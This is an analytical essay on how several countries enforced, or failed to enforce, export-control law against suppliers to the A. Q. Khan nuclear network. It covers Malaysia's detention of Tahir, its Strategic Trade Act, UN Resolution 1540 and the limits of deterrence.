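Police arrested Tahir in Kuala Lumpur on 28 May 2004, three months after publishing their report, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that day. The government did not charge him but held him under the Internal Security Act of 1960, which let it detain people it considered a threat without trial. Detention orders lasted two years, and the government could renew them. In June 2006, according to Human Rights Watch (2006), it extended the detention of eight alleged Islamist militants who had spent four years in custody without charge.

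The deputy internal security minister, Noh Omar, said Tahir's presence had exposed Malaysia to possible attack and economic sanctions. He called Tahir's activities illegal "at an international level", according to VOA's *Malaysia Arrests Suspected Senior Figure in Nuclear Network* (2004). But no international court could try a private person for selling centrifuge parts, and Noh named no Malaysian law that Tahir had broken. Dawn reported that he also disclosed that Libyans from the nuclear programme had secretly trained in Malaysia under an arrangement Tahir had made.

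In May 2008 the government was still justifying the detention. The home minister, Syed Hamid Albar, told parliament that the network, if nobody had stopped it, would have put Malaysia at risk of breaching its obligations under the NPT (Malaysiakini's *Tahir's arrest averted economic sanctions*). But the police had written in 2004 that the treaty did not control such components at all, and if they were right, the exports could not have put Malaysia in breach of it.

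The Abolish ISA Movement, a Malaysian coalition of 83 organisations, called for an open and fair trial and warned that the government risked appearing to take part in a cover-up, according to FORUM-ASIA's *Malaysian government risks being seen as involved in a cover-up* (2008). The link to the prime minister's son made the suspicion inevitable, but nothing shows that it was the reason for Tahir's detention. The government had no export offence to charge him with, so it would have needed the Internal Security Act to hold him in any case.

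On 6 June 2008 Malaysia released Tahir. Syed Hamid said Tahir was no longer a threat and the authorities had investigated what they needed to. According to Lanka Business Online, Tahir could not leave the country, had to report to the police every week and needed permission to go out at night.

He had spent just over four years in custody, longer than Gotthard Lerch, whom a German court convicted. Detention was therefore effective in taking Tahir out of the trade. But without a trial, the government did not have to prove its allegations, and he could not rebut them in open court. Other suppliers did not learn which acts Malaysia would punish, and no judge could confiscate Tahir's earnings.

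It also affected the foreign cases. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Libya* (2010) lists a statement that Tahir made on 7 June 2006, two years into his detention, which prosecutors attached to the South African plea agreement. Because Gerhard Wisser pleaded guilty, nobody had to cross-examine Tahir about it. In Germany, Lerch had the right to question witnesses against him. Time (2011) reported that Malaysia refused to let Tahir travel there and instead sent written testimony, which the court could not admit. Tahir faced no trial in Malaysia that would have kept him from going.

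### The Strategic Trade Act

After the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, Malaysia had to report on its controls. According to Lieggi and Sabatini, it told the Council's committee that its export laws were mainly "based on economic reasons" but that it needed no help implementing the resolution. The cabinet decided in October 2005 to have a comprehensive law drafted. Parliament's lower house did not pass it until 5 April 2010, a week before President Barack Obama's nuclear security summit in Washington.

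The SCOPE scandal thus explains why Malaysia needed the law, but not why it acted that month. Lieggi and Sabatini point to two later developments. Dubai had tightened its controls on transshipment under American pressure, and smugglers, especially those buying for Iran, had moved some of their traffic to Malaysian ports. From August 2008 the United States charged, convicted or sentenced defendants in at least six cases involving American military technology that had passed through Malaysia. In February 2009 the American ambassador publicly urged Malaysia to move faster. Najib Razak, who became prime minister that year, wanted better relations with Washington, and American experts helped draft the law. Lieggi and Sabatini call it one of the "house gifts" that governments brought to the summit, although the upper house did not approve it until May.

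The Strategic Trade Act took effect on 1 January 2011. Anyone who exports goods or technology on an official list, or sends them through Malaysia in transit, needs a permit. The list follows those of the international supplier groups. Exporting technology includes sending a file abroad or reading out a technical document over the telephone. Under the act's catch-all control, exporters must also notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item if they know, or have reason to believe, that it may help a programme for weapons of mass destruction. Under the equivalent German rule, prosecutors must prove that the exporter actually knew, so the Malaysian standard is easier for prosecutors to meet, at least on paper.

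The act would have applied to nearly everyone involved in the SCOPE order. The company would have needed a permit for centrifuge parts whatever it believed about the customer. Under the *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), ignorance reduced the penalty but was not a complete defence. Urs Tinner could have faced a separate charge of giving technical assistance to a weapons programme, even for help given outside Malaysia, because the act applies abroad to people of any nationality.

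The original penalties were severe. The table gives the minimums in the bill for exporting listed goods other than arms without a permit.

| | Person | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the export was unlawful, or intended it to be | 10 years in prison, a fine of 10 million ringgit, or both | Fine of 20 million ringgit |
| Neither knew nor intended this | 5 years in prison, a fine of 5 million ringgit, or both | Fine of 10 million ringgit |

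A company that knowingly broke the law would therefore have lost more than SCOPE's entire order was worth. A court could impose the death penalty for arms exports that led to a death.

### Softer penalties and an uncertain record

Businesses complained that the act was too harsh and defined brokering (arranging deals for others) so broadly that it could include freight companies and insurers. Parliament amended it in 2017. The amendment turned the minimum penalties into maximums and allowed the government, with the public prosecutor's consent, to let suspects settle a case by paying up to half the maximum fine. In an analysis published by Conventus Law (2017), a lawyer welcomed these changes as a way to encourage companies to report their own mistakes. The amendment also gave enforcement powers to officers of the Atomic Energy Licensing Board, so people with nuclear expertise could take part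 in investigations.

Brokering now covers only deals between two foreign countries. Tahir's order at SCOPE would not count, because the goods started in Malaysia. Prosecutors could probably still charge someone in his position with exporting, since the bill defines exporting to include causing goods to leave the country. But they would have to show that he caused the shipment, which is harder than showing that he arranged a sale.

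Lieggi and Sabatini doubted from the start that officials would enforce the law strictly. They expected many officials to resist blocking a shipment without clear proof that it was meant for weapons, because high-tech exports are vital to Malaysia's economy. According to MITI, the authorities had approved 22,350 permit applications by the end of 2019. In September 2025 the ministry extended controls to more unlisted items usable in nuclear or missile programmes.

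Much less is public about punishment. MITI's *Regulatory Updates* (2025), an overview for exporters, gives no number of prosecutions, but it acknowledges gaps in the enforcement provisions and announces an amendment for 2026. Regulations from 2022 set out how suspects can settle, so some violations may end in a payment instead of a trial. A lack of reported trials could therefore mean that companies comply, settle, or break the law undetected.

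The best-known recent cases concern AI chips, the processors that train and run advanced AI models. Police opened an investigation under the act in April 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). Customs officers seized two shipments of servers in June and October 2026. No charges in these cases had been publicly reported by mid-November.

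## Resolution 1540 and the attempt to repair national laws

In 2004 Malaysian police found no export offence to charge anyone with, partly because nothing had clearly obliged Malaysia to create one. On 28 April, 12 weeks after Khan's televised confession, the UN Security Council imposed that obligation on every state through Resolution 1540. All 15 members voted for the resolution (UN Security Council, 2004), including Germany and Pakistan, which held elected seats that year.

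President Bush had called for such a resolution in September 2003, a few weeks before the seizure of the BBC China, and he pressed the UN Security Council to pass it in his February 2004 speech describing the network. In the preamble to *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the Council expresses concern about terrorists first and illicit trafficking second. Khan's customers were governments, so a resolution written with terrorists in mind would not obviously cover his trade.

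### The duties in the text

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it give binding orders when it finds a threat to international peace. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that states must do what the Council "decides" in such a resolution. When the Council only "calls upon" states to act, it is making a request.

Paragraph 1 forbids states from supporting non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, make, possess, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That covers a private workshop and, arguably, a government scientist who sells his employer's technology without permission. Khan was a non-state actor if, as Pakistan maintains, he acted without authorization, but his status is much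 less clear if his superiors approved the sales, as many experts suspect.

Paragraph 2 obliges every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing or transferring such weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and finance. Such laws alone would have done little against SCOPE, the Malaysian factory, because it made centrifuge parts. A prosecutor would have had to link the parts to a weapon and show that the managers knew of the link.

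Paragraph 3 matters most for private suppliers because it covers "related materials", a term that includes equipment and technology. States must account for these items, protect them physically, and police their borders against trafficking and brokering. They must also control exports, transit, transshipment and re-export, along with the financing and transport of such trade, check end users, and punish violations. Almost every step of the Libyan order falls under one of these requirements, from Tahir's deals to the repackaging in Dubai and the false end-user certificates. The requirements apply whoever the buyer is, because their stated purpose is to prevent proliferation in general.

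Germany, Switzerland and South Africa already had most of these laws in 2004, while Malaysia had to write them. Resolution 1540 gave the United Arab Emirates a clear duty to control the traffic through Dubai, and gave Pakistan, though outside the NPT, an international obligation to control people like Khan.

### What the Council left to each government

The Council did not attach a list of goods. Its definition of related materials refers to items covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", which brings in the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) without naming them. But in paragraph 6 the Council only recognises that national control lists are useful and calls on states to develop them when necessary. According to a World Trade Organization (WTO) guide, neither the resolution nor the committee that oversees it requires any particular list. A government can therefore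 adopt an export law that does not cover the item a trafficker wants.

The resolution also leaves the choice of penalties open. They must be "appropriate" and may be criminal or civil, so a state can choose fines alone. The text does not clearly rule out a sentence as light as the one Albrecht Migule received in Germany.

The resolution requires states to both pass and enforce laws, but does not provide for inspectors to check that they do. The Stimson Center describes the resolution's approach as collaborative, with no required sanctions or other enforcement mechanism. Paragraph 4 created a committee of all the Security Council's members, at first for two years, and called on states to report to it within six months on what they had done or planned to do.

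The resolution also does little for prosecutors who need evidence from abroad. Paragraph 3 mentions international cooperation "when necessary", and paragraph 10 calls for cooperative action against trafficking, but neither obliges a government to answer another country's request for mutual legal assistance. The resolution was already in force when South Africa left most of Germany's requests about Gotthard Lerch unanswered. Officials were still working on the problem in March 2026, when the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) held a forum in Manila on using its legal-assistance treaty against export offences, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

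In June 2005 the NSG made effective export controls in the receiving country a criterion for supplying trigger-list items and a factor to consider for dual-use items. A country without controls thus risked losing access to nuclear technology, a penalty that the Security Council had not imposed. The rule is weaker for dual-use items, which make up most of what traffickers buy, because a supplying government need only weigh the recipient's controls. The spark gaps that Asher Karni sent to Pakistan through South Africa were dual-use items. South Africa also had a full set of export laws at the time, so a supplier who checked only its legislation would have approved the sale.

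### Objections to the Council as a lawmaker

According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, states and observers asked during the negotiations whether the Council was taking on a legislative role. They also worried that the resolution would legitimise the weapons of states that already had them, and asked why it contained no duty to disarm.

The complaint that the Council was making law is serious. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, usually after their parliaments have had a say. Resolution 1540 is a general rule with no end date, and 15 governments, five of them permanent members with nuclear weapons, wrote it for about 190. Its defenders can reply that every UN member accepted the Charter, which gives the Council this power once it finds a threat to peace, and that a treaty would have bound only the willing, as Malaysia's long delay over its Additional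 Protocol suggests. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the British diplomat MacNaughtan told the Council in March 2026 that the resolution was still the only universal, legally binding instrument of its kind. This is a good reason not to wait for a treaty, though it will not satisfy a government that had no vote on the rules.

The Council made concessions to the critics. Paragraph 5 protects states' rights and obligations under the existing treaties, and paragraph 2 lets states legislate according to their own procedures. The Acronym Institute thinks the final text met many of the critics' concerns but left some distrust, perhaps more about the Council's process than about the result. The critics got very little on disarmament, since the preamble only encourages states to carry out the disarmament treaties they have joined.

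The concessions help to explain the gaps. A mandatory list, minimum sentences and inspectors would have intruded much further into national law, and a text with them would probably not have won all 15 votes. Resistance continued at a later Council meeting on renewing the committee's mandate, where one delegate insisted that it must not include "any intrusive powers", according to a UN summary.

### Reports and matrices

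By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council. The other eight were more than 21 years late. In addition, 157 states had named an official as their contact point for the resolution.

These numbers are a poor measure of quality, because the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* let each state decide the format and contents of its report. The committee therefore has its experts sort the information into a country matrix, a form with a field for each element of the resolution. They start from the national report and add information from other official sources. An "X" means they found evidence of a relevant measure. A question mark means the evidence is incomplete or may not be relevant, and a blank means there is too little information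 to enter either mark.

The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* page states that an "X" does not mean that the state has fully met its obligation, and that the matrices are "not a tool for measuring compliance". The committee also shows each matrix to the government concerned and publishes it only with that government's consent. If the committee had drawn up a matrix for South Africa in 2001, it could reasonably have put an "X" beside export controls, even though Tradefin sent its lathe back to Dubai without a permit that year.

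The committee introduced the matrices in 2005 and revised the template in 2013 and 2017, partly to reduce the number of fields, so a simple count of "X" marks over the whole period would mislead. The matrices are still useful for finding which laws a country lacks. The Chaudfontaine Group's *A Reviewed W3H Methodology* (2026), a guide by experts from universities, industry and government to drafting and reviewing trade controls, credits them with identifying the main elements of a control system.

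The committee finished its second comprehensive review in November 2022, covering developments since 2016. It recorded progress but called full implementation a long-term task, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2024). The committee's chair, Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, used almost the same words when addressing the Council in August 2025, according to a UN press release.

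### An outside index

Nobody has an official mandate to assess how well national controls work. The nearest substitute is a private ranking from the Institute for Science and International Security, which has also documented much of the Khan network. In *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024) scored 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators, using information from 2022 and 2023. A country can earn up to 1,300 points, including up to 200 for its legislation and 400 for enforcing it.

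The average score was 579, up from 546 in the 2021 edition. The number of countries with at least two-thirds of the points rose from 36 to 41, and the number with less than a third fell from 80 to 64. Small changes in method make the editions hard to compare exactly, but the average also rose on the 99 indicators that stayed the same.

The improvement among transshipment countries is more relevant to the Khan case. Of the 58 countries that Albright and colleagues place in this group, 25 earned more than half the points, up from 15 two years earlier. The 25 include the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia. The table gives the results for the four countries whose cases went furthest and for the Emirates, where the network had its hub.

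| Country | Rank among 200 | Points out of 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 11 | 1,026 |
| Switzerland | 29 | 954 |
| United Arab Emirates | 36 | 899 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 882 |
| South Africa | 41 | 878 |

Malaysia, which passed a comprehensive law in 2010, now scores slightly above South Africa, which has had one since 1993. A similar index in 2003 would presumably have put South Africa far ahead, although factories in both countries were then working for the same Libyan customer. Pakistan and Turkey, where other parts of the trade took place, are not in the top 50.

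The index relies mostly on public information and partly on expert judgement. Some of its data come from the 1540 matrices, whose entries on legislation were checked against the laws themselves. The index cannot account for what intelligence services know or how governments use that knowledge, which mattered most in 2003.

### Laws adopted and cases tried

Countries did best on legislation, for which they collectively earned 63 per cent of the available points. They earned 42 per cent for enforcement and 30 per cent for preventing the financing of proliferation.

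Even that part is far from finished. Albright and colleagues count only 76 countries with export laws that cover both nuclear-specific and dual-use goods, and Morocco was the only addition since the 2021 edition. Average scores are rising faster than the number of such laws, so most recent gains must come from other improvements. In Southeast Asia, six of ASEAN's 11 members have export-control laws, according to UNODA. Kenya was still working on one this year. Its draft, which the parliamentary monitoring group Mzalendo publishes as *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026*, has sections on searching premises without a warrant and forfeiting goods without a prosecution.

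The European Union has one regulation on dual-use exports, but its members differ on whether suspicion of a weapons use is enough to restrict an exporter. Under the common catch-all control, an exporter who knows of a weapons use must tell the authorities. Each government may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. Austria, Finland, Hungary and Sweden are among those that have done so, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia have not. A trader who suspected a weapons use and shipped anyway could therefore be guilty in Austria but might not be in the Netherlands.

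Figures on what happens to offenders are much harder to find than figures on trade. In 2024 EU governments authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion, up from €71 billion the year before, and refused 487 transactions on security grounds. The European Commission announcement that gives these figures, *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026), does not include the number of investigations, charges or convictions.

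Licence refusals are a poor measure of enforcement because they cover only exporters who applied for permission, and offenders like Migule never did. Prosecution figures would be better, but they are also ambiguous. Germany, for example, has many known cases partly because its customs service looks for them. A useful statistic would show how many suspected violations the authorities investigated and how each case ended, including those that ended in a fine or a settlement.

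UNODA reports that several officials drew a similar conclusion at a forum Japan and the Philippines held in Manila in March 2026. They said that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to judge an export control system. They also wanted to know how early a government spots risks and how seriously companies carry out their own checks.

### Russia's wartime purchases

Albright and colleagues write that, despite the improved laws, large numbers of dual-use goods have continued to reach Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some of them from countries that oppose the war. They say illicit buyers use false end users and transshipment, as Khan's partners did in Dubai, and also route their payments through countries with weak controls.

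This is an imperfect test of Resolution 1540. The goods mostly serve a conventional war, which the resolution does not cover, and many governments have not joined the sanctions against Russia. But the same licensing offices and customs services handle both these goods and those the resolution covers. Conditions have also improved since Khan's time, because the supplying countries now have long control lists, know who the buyer is, and have a strong political interest in stopping the goods. Even so, the Commission's announcement lists preventing circumvention, with the help of third countries, as unfinished work. A good law in the exporting country is much less effective once the goods reach a country that does not apply similar controls.

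Freight companies could catch some of these shipments. In March 2026 the logistics group DHL told the committee's experts and UN staff that it screens shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and European sanctions lists. Such screening can stop a known trafficker, but a newly founded front company will not be on any list.

### Help for poorer states and a divided committee

The resolution imposes the same obligations on a small island state as on Germany, although one may have a handful of customs officers and the other thousands. The Council anticipated this objection and, in paragraph 7, invited states with the means to help those that lack laws, experience or money. In Resolution 2325, adopted in 2016, it also urged the committee to take account of each state's ability to make and export sensitive goods. This answers part of the objection, since a country with no relevant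 industry or port can reasonably do less. But it does little to help a poor country with a busy port, where a trafficker may choose to send goods because nobody inspects them.

According to the 1540 Committee, 46 states and 20 organisations offer assistance, but the Committee received only five new requests in 2025. A lack of need can hardly explain the low number, since 64 countries score less than a third of the index's points. Some governments probably have more urgent uses for their officials' time, and others may not expect much from asking. Several Council members said at the March 2026 meeting that developing countries had limited access to technical assistance.

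The Council has extended the committee's original two-year mandate several times, most recently until the end of November 2032, according to a statement by the committee's chair (1540 Committee, 2025). When the Council met on 16 March 2026, the committee had no chair because members were still negotiating who would lead the Council's committees that year. Only six of the committee's nine expert posts were filled.

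Any member of the committee can block a proposal from its experts. The United States wants the experts to have more freedom, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly. In November 2025 the American delegation complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. The disputes have also delayed the annual work programme. The UAE Mission to the UN once welcomed the adoption of a programme "after two years of stalemate", and in August 2025 the committee was again without one for that year. The committee did adopt a programme for 2026.

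The committee still took part in 26 outreach events in the year before the March meeting and published its first guide to national export controls, which is not binding on states. It is now updating the matrices for another comprehensive review, due by December 2027.

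## What the four national cases share and where they differ

Governments have made more progress since 2004 in writing export laws than in enforcing them. To punish a private supplier, a state first needs a law that makes the act an offence. Someone in government then has to notice the offence, and the suspect has to be in that state or in a country that will extradite him. Prosecutors have to obtain the evidence and, for most charges, prove that the supplier knew what the goods were for. The government also has to want the case to succeed.

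A case can fail at any of these six steps. If a state succeeds at each step four times out of five, and the steps are independent, it will punish about a quarter of offenders, because 0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26. Making one step certain raises the share to about a third. If the law does not make the conduct an offence, the state can punish no one, however good its police are.

### Six steps in four countries

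The table applies the steps to the Libyan order, which suppliers in all four countries worked on.

| Step | Germany: Lerch | Switzerland: the Tinners | South Africa: Meyer, Wisser, Geiges | Malaysia: SCOPE, Tahir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act is an offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No export offence |
| The state notices it | After Libya's disclosures | After foreign disclosures | After an American warning, and slowly | After American and British officers brought the case |
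| The suspect is within reach | After extradition, without the treason count | Yes, after one extradition | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence can be obtained | Little from abroad | Plenty, until the government destroyed it | Yes, including the plant | Factory records, but few drawings |
| Knowledge can be proved | Only in part, through a negotiated confession | Yes, through admissions | Yes, through Meyer's statement and two pleas | No court tested it |
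| The state wants to punish | Yes | Prosecutors did, the government did not | Partly: all prison terms suspended | Held Tahir without charge |
| Main failure | Evidence | Will to punish | Noticing | Missing offence |

The last row is a judgement, and the South African entry is the most debatable. Nobody there went to prison, so a lack of will could also be to blame. But prosecutors did win convictions, whereas the authorities nearly missed the plant. In the German case, evidence and knowledge are hard to separate because the missing witnesses were the people who could have said what Lerch knew.

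The row also describes particular cases rather than permanent national weaknesses. Germany had no offence with which to charge Team Industries when it sold Pakistan frequency converters in 1979, and it failed to notice Albrecht Migule's 62 consignments. Malaysia is the only one of the four countries where the law itself was the main obstacle to punishing work on the Libyan order.

All four countries had trouble with the second step. None discovered the Libyan order through its own customs or licensing system, and each acted on information that came, directly or indirectly, from foreign intelligence services or from Libya. This dependence later caused problems, because a service that has exposed a supplier may not want a court to learn how. Time reports that such reluctance weakened the case against Lerch. The CIA's relationship with the Tinners gave the Swiss government a reason to limit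 their trial.

According to the same article, the American government insisted on a closed trial when South African prosecutors asked for help from American experts. It adds that the prosecutors feared their case was too weak to take to court. Their fear is surprising, since the police had found the plant itself, but it makes more sense if the prosecutors expected to lose the American experts after the judge refused to close the trial.

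### The Netherlands, Britain, Turkey and the Emirates

The Dutch businessman Henk Slebos befriended Khan when both were students in Delft. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reports that Dutch investigators suspected him in 1979 of exporting special steel tubes to Pakistan but could prove nothing. A court convicted him in 1983 of sending an American oscilloscope to Pakistan through the United Arab Emirates. His firms still averaged one shipment a week to Pakistan during the 1990s, and he ignored several warnings from export-control officials.

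Prosecutors charged Slebos again in 2004. In December 2005 a court in Alkmaar convicted him of five violations, involving goods such as graphite, bearings and O-rings, and sentenced him to a year in prison with eight months suspended, according to Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted*. Dawn reported that prosecutors had asked for 18 months. In January 2009 the Amsterdam appeal court sentenced him to 18 months, six of them suspended, and set the fines at 135,000 euros.

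In *Sentence for key AQ Khan middleman marks decades of failed Dutch export* (2009), Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, blames a lack of political will, pointing out that the authorities had known of the middleman's dealings with Khan since the late 1970s. This fits the 1990s, when officials knew enough to warn him repeatedly, but earlier the law was also at fault. Dutch officials once asked two companies not to deliver 6,200 unfinished centrifuge rotor tubes to Pakistan, but the officials had no specific export ban to invoke, and the companies went ahead.

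British customs spent four years investigating Peter Griffin, an engineer who had run an export business from Dubai and whom Tahir had named to the Malaysian police. The inquiry covered a dozen countries and appears to have ended without charges around the beginning of 2008, according to Dawn's *Inquiry against Khan network suspect dropped*, which relays a report in the Sunday Times. Two explanations have been given for the lack of charges, and both may be true. Griffin, who denies involvement in any weapons programme, said investigators had no evidence, while Time's explanation is that he had sold his goods with the approval of British customs.

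Griffin's case is therefore weak evidence that British enforcement failed. The BBC withdrew its report of uncorroborated allegations about Libya and paid him £30,000, according to *Peter Griffin*, a notice from the London law firm Carter-Ruck. Abu Siddiqui's case is stronger evidence. He received a suspended sentence and a small fine for illegally exporting metallurgical equipment to Pakistan, and Breivik and Toft knew of no other British trial by early 2007.

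Tahir had also named two Turkish engineers. One died in 2004, before any investigation began. The other and two of his employees came under investigation and faced up to 20 years in prison if convicted. The Turkish case was still unfinished in 2012, when Albright and Rietz wrote that few people expected a prosecution. Emirati investigators looked into Griffin's Dubai company and closed the matter without charges. Dubai was the network's hub for shipping and money, but the Emirates are not among the eight countries where Breivik and Toft report arrests or prosecutions.

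Japan got a result much faster. Four executives at Mitutoyo were in custody from August 2006 and had pleaded guilty by December to illegally exporting equipment to Malaysia. IAEA inspectors had allegedly found some of the company's machines in Libya, but the offence was an export from Japan, so the prosecutors apparently did not need witnesses from Dubai or Tripoli. German prosecutors had the same advantage against Ernst Piffl.

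### Whether punishment could deter a supplier

The law deters a supplier who weighs only profit and punishment if the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity exceeds the gain. Breivik and Toft counted about 15 people charged in eight countries by February 2007, with sentences ranging from fines to seven years in prison. Albright and Rietz estimated that the network had more than 50 key people. Together, these figures suggest about a 30 per cent chance of being charged and a lower chance of being convicted.

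The Tinner family received 25.6 million Swiss francs in all, and its three members spent a combined total of about eight years in custody, or 3.2 million francs for each year in custody. The 25.6 million is gross and includes money from the CIA. After the family paid its suppliers, 13.2 million francs of Tahir's money remained, or about 1.65 million for each year in custody, before wages and other costs.

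The Tinners could not have known in 1998 that they would be caught. If they had expected a 30 per cent chance of eight years in custody, their expected punishment would have been 2.4 years. Prison alone would therefore have deterred them only if they had valued a year of freedom at more than 5.5 million francs (13.2 million divided by 2.4).

These numbers are rough. The 15 and the 50 come from different counts, and some of those charged had supplied only Pakistan and may not be among the 50. The count of charges also predates 2011, when Switzerland formally charged the Tinners. The calculation leaves out legal fees, lost business and years under investigation, which make the punishment heavier.

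Another error, probably larger, works in the opposite direction, because the 30 per cent is the chance of facing charges after intelligence services had exposed the network. A supplier deciding in the 1990s whether to sell to the network could see Migule's suspended sentence and Slebos's weekly shipments, and would reasonably have put his own risk much lower.

Confiscation can change a supplier's expected profit more than a few extra months in prison can. If courts take exactly what convicted suppliers earned, but only three suppliers in ten are caught, the trade is still profitable on average because the other seven keep everything. To cancel the expected profit, courts would have to take more than 3.3 times the gain (1 divided by 0.3). Lerch paid only the court's estimate of his earnings. Wisser forfeited more than three times the commission he admitted, which was close to the break-even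 point if he told the truth about the commission. The Swiss court took almost nothing of what Tahir had paid the Tinners.

Export controls can also make evasion more profitable, because a buyer who cannot order openly has to pay more. The CIA believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million. When the agency told the Libyans this, they said they had thought the price was $200 million, according to a memoir by its former director, George Tenet, quoted by RUSI. If controls raise smugglers' profits, the expected punishment has to rise too, or the controls will attract people who would not have taken the risk for an ordinary margin.

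In *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*, Perkovich (2006) considers greed the central motive of the main suppliers. But not everyone who worked for the network stood to make a fortune. Perkovich quotes an interview with the journalist Steve Coll in which Daniel Geiges, Wisser's engineer in South Africa, said he had been three years from retirement. Geiges thought he would lose his position and part of his pension if he reported the job, and he feared making a fool of himself if the deal turned out to be legal.

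An employee in that position was fairly certain to lose his income immediately if he refused, while punishment for taking part was remote. A way to report his suspicions without losing that income would have influenced him more than longer prison sentences. Geiges was also probably more valuable as a potential informant than any customs officer, because he saw the drawings while the plant was still being built.

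### Whether weak law attracted the network

The network worked in Switzerland and South Africa because Khan or his partners already knew people there who understood enrichment equipment. It would have avoided both countries if it had simply looked for the weakest laws.

*Exploring the use of 'third countries' in proliferation networks* (Salisbury, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion about Malaysia. It compares Khan's operation there with Iranian and North Korean ones and argues that a country's level of development and the traffickers' personal connections often matter as much as lax regulation. The SCOPE order fits this argument well, because Tahir had a Malaysian wife and permanent residency, and Malaysia had workshops that could machine precise metal parts. Many countries with equally weak laws had neither attraction for him.

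Salisbury also cites a survey of 122 cases of illicit Iranian procurement. China accounted for 38 of them and the Emirates for 13. The United States had six, Austria five and Spain four, while Malaysia had three, plus two that it shared with Singapore. The United States, Austria and Spain have much longer experience of export controls than Malaysia, yet each had about as many cases or more, presumably because they make things that Iran wants. But the survey includes only discovered cases, and a country that investigates more will discover more.

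There is also some good evidence that export controls mattered, not just commercial links. An analysis published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) calls Malaysia "an ideal choice" for Iranian buyers because it largely lacked controls on transshipment. Dubai's tighter rules pushed Iranian traffic towards Malaysian ports, which would not be expected if only commercial links mattered.

Both views can be right, because they concern different activities. A trader can send a container through another port within days, so a small difference in law may decide the route. Moving a factory is much harder, since it requires machines, skilled workers and a manager the buyer trusts. Stricter transit rules can therefore divert shipments, but they may have little effect on where the network makes its parts.

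Dubai shows how long such commercial relationships can last. Pakistan was already using companies there to hide its purchases in the late 1970s, according to an article from the Washington Institute, an American research organisation. In 1980 a reporter traced electrical inverters bought in Canada to a Dubai trading company. Pakistan also used firms in Kuwait and Sharjah, but Dubai became the centre of Khan's export business two decades later.

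### The Pakistani state and the intelligence services

Weak laws in the supplier countries also do little to explain the nuclear exports from Pakistan itself. Breivik and Toft write that Khan had access to cargo planes and that nobody inspected his laboratory's imports or exports. At an arms exhibition in Karachi in November 2000, the laboratory's stand offered brochures for nuclear technology, and its staff told a journalist that the government had approved all the items for export. Pakistani intelligence denied that the brochures were authentic. General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, later admitted that Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges to Iran, but denied ever controlling Khan.

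Analysts differ on what this proves. In a 2005 thesis quoted in a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Christopher Clary traces Khan's business to the network that bought for the Pakistani state in the 1970s and 1980s, but he calls the result a loss of state control. Albright and Rietz think Khan acted outside government authority in supplying Iran and Libya, and went beyond what the government had allowed with North Korea. Breivik and Toft find it implausible that nobody powerful at least tolerated the trade, given how tightly the military guarded the programme.

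Whichever account is right, a German or Swiss export law could not stop surplus centrifuges from leaving Pakistan without inspection. The Pakistani state's involvement or negligence therefore explains the hardware sent to Iran and North Korea better than weak supplier laws do. It explains much less of the Libyan order, which depended on private workshops, mostly in countries with export laws.

Western intelligence services could have acted earlier against Khan and his suppliers. In the 1970s American officials persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest Khan, so they could keep watching him. In 2000 the British customs investigator Atif Amin found evidence that the network was supplying Libya, but MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, pulled him off the case, according to a Sunday Times report relayed by Dawn. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation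 Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that American and British intelligence knew of the Libyan shipments by 2000 and let the network continue until it seemed dangerous.

Waiting let the services follow the parts on the BBC China from the factory onward. German intelligence also learned from Khan's correspondence with Piffl that Slebos was to arrange the transport of one order, which led to the interception of a load of centrifuge bearings. But the delay had a serious drawback, because Libya received its weapon documents after the services had learned of the trade, and nobody can be sure that every copy has been found.

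### What better enforcement could have prevented

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who had advised the US State Department, doubts that supply controls can stop centrifuge programmes for long. He studied the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and concludes that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. A secret plant of this type would also be extremely hard to detect. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says governments should pay more attention to the security fears and desire for status that make states want nuclear weapons.

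If Kemp is right, even perfect enforcement against Khan's suppliers would only have delayed proliferation. But he makes an exception for states that cannot run a research programme, naming Libya and possibly Iraq, and accepts that barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse. This is compatible with an early study by Union Carbide, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, the study found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly. So export controls are most useful against customers that depend most on a supplier like Khan.

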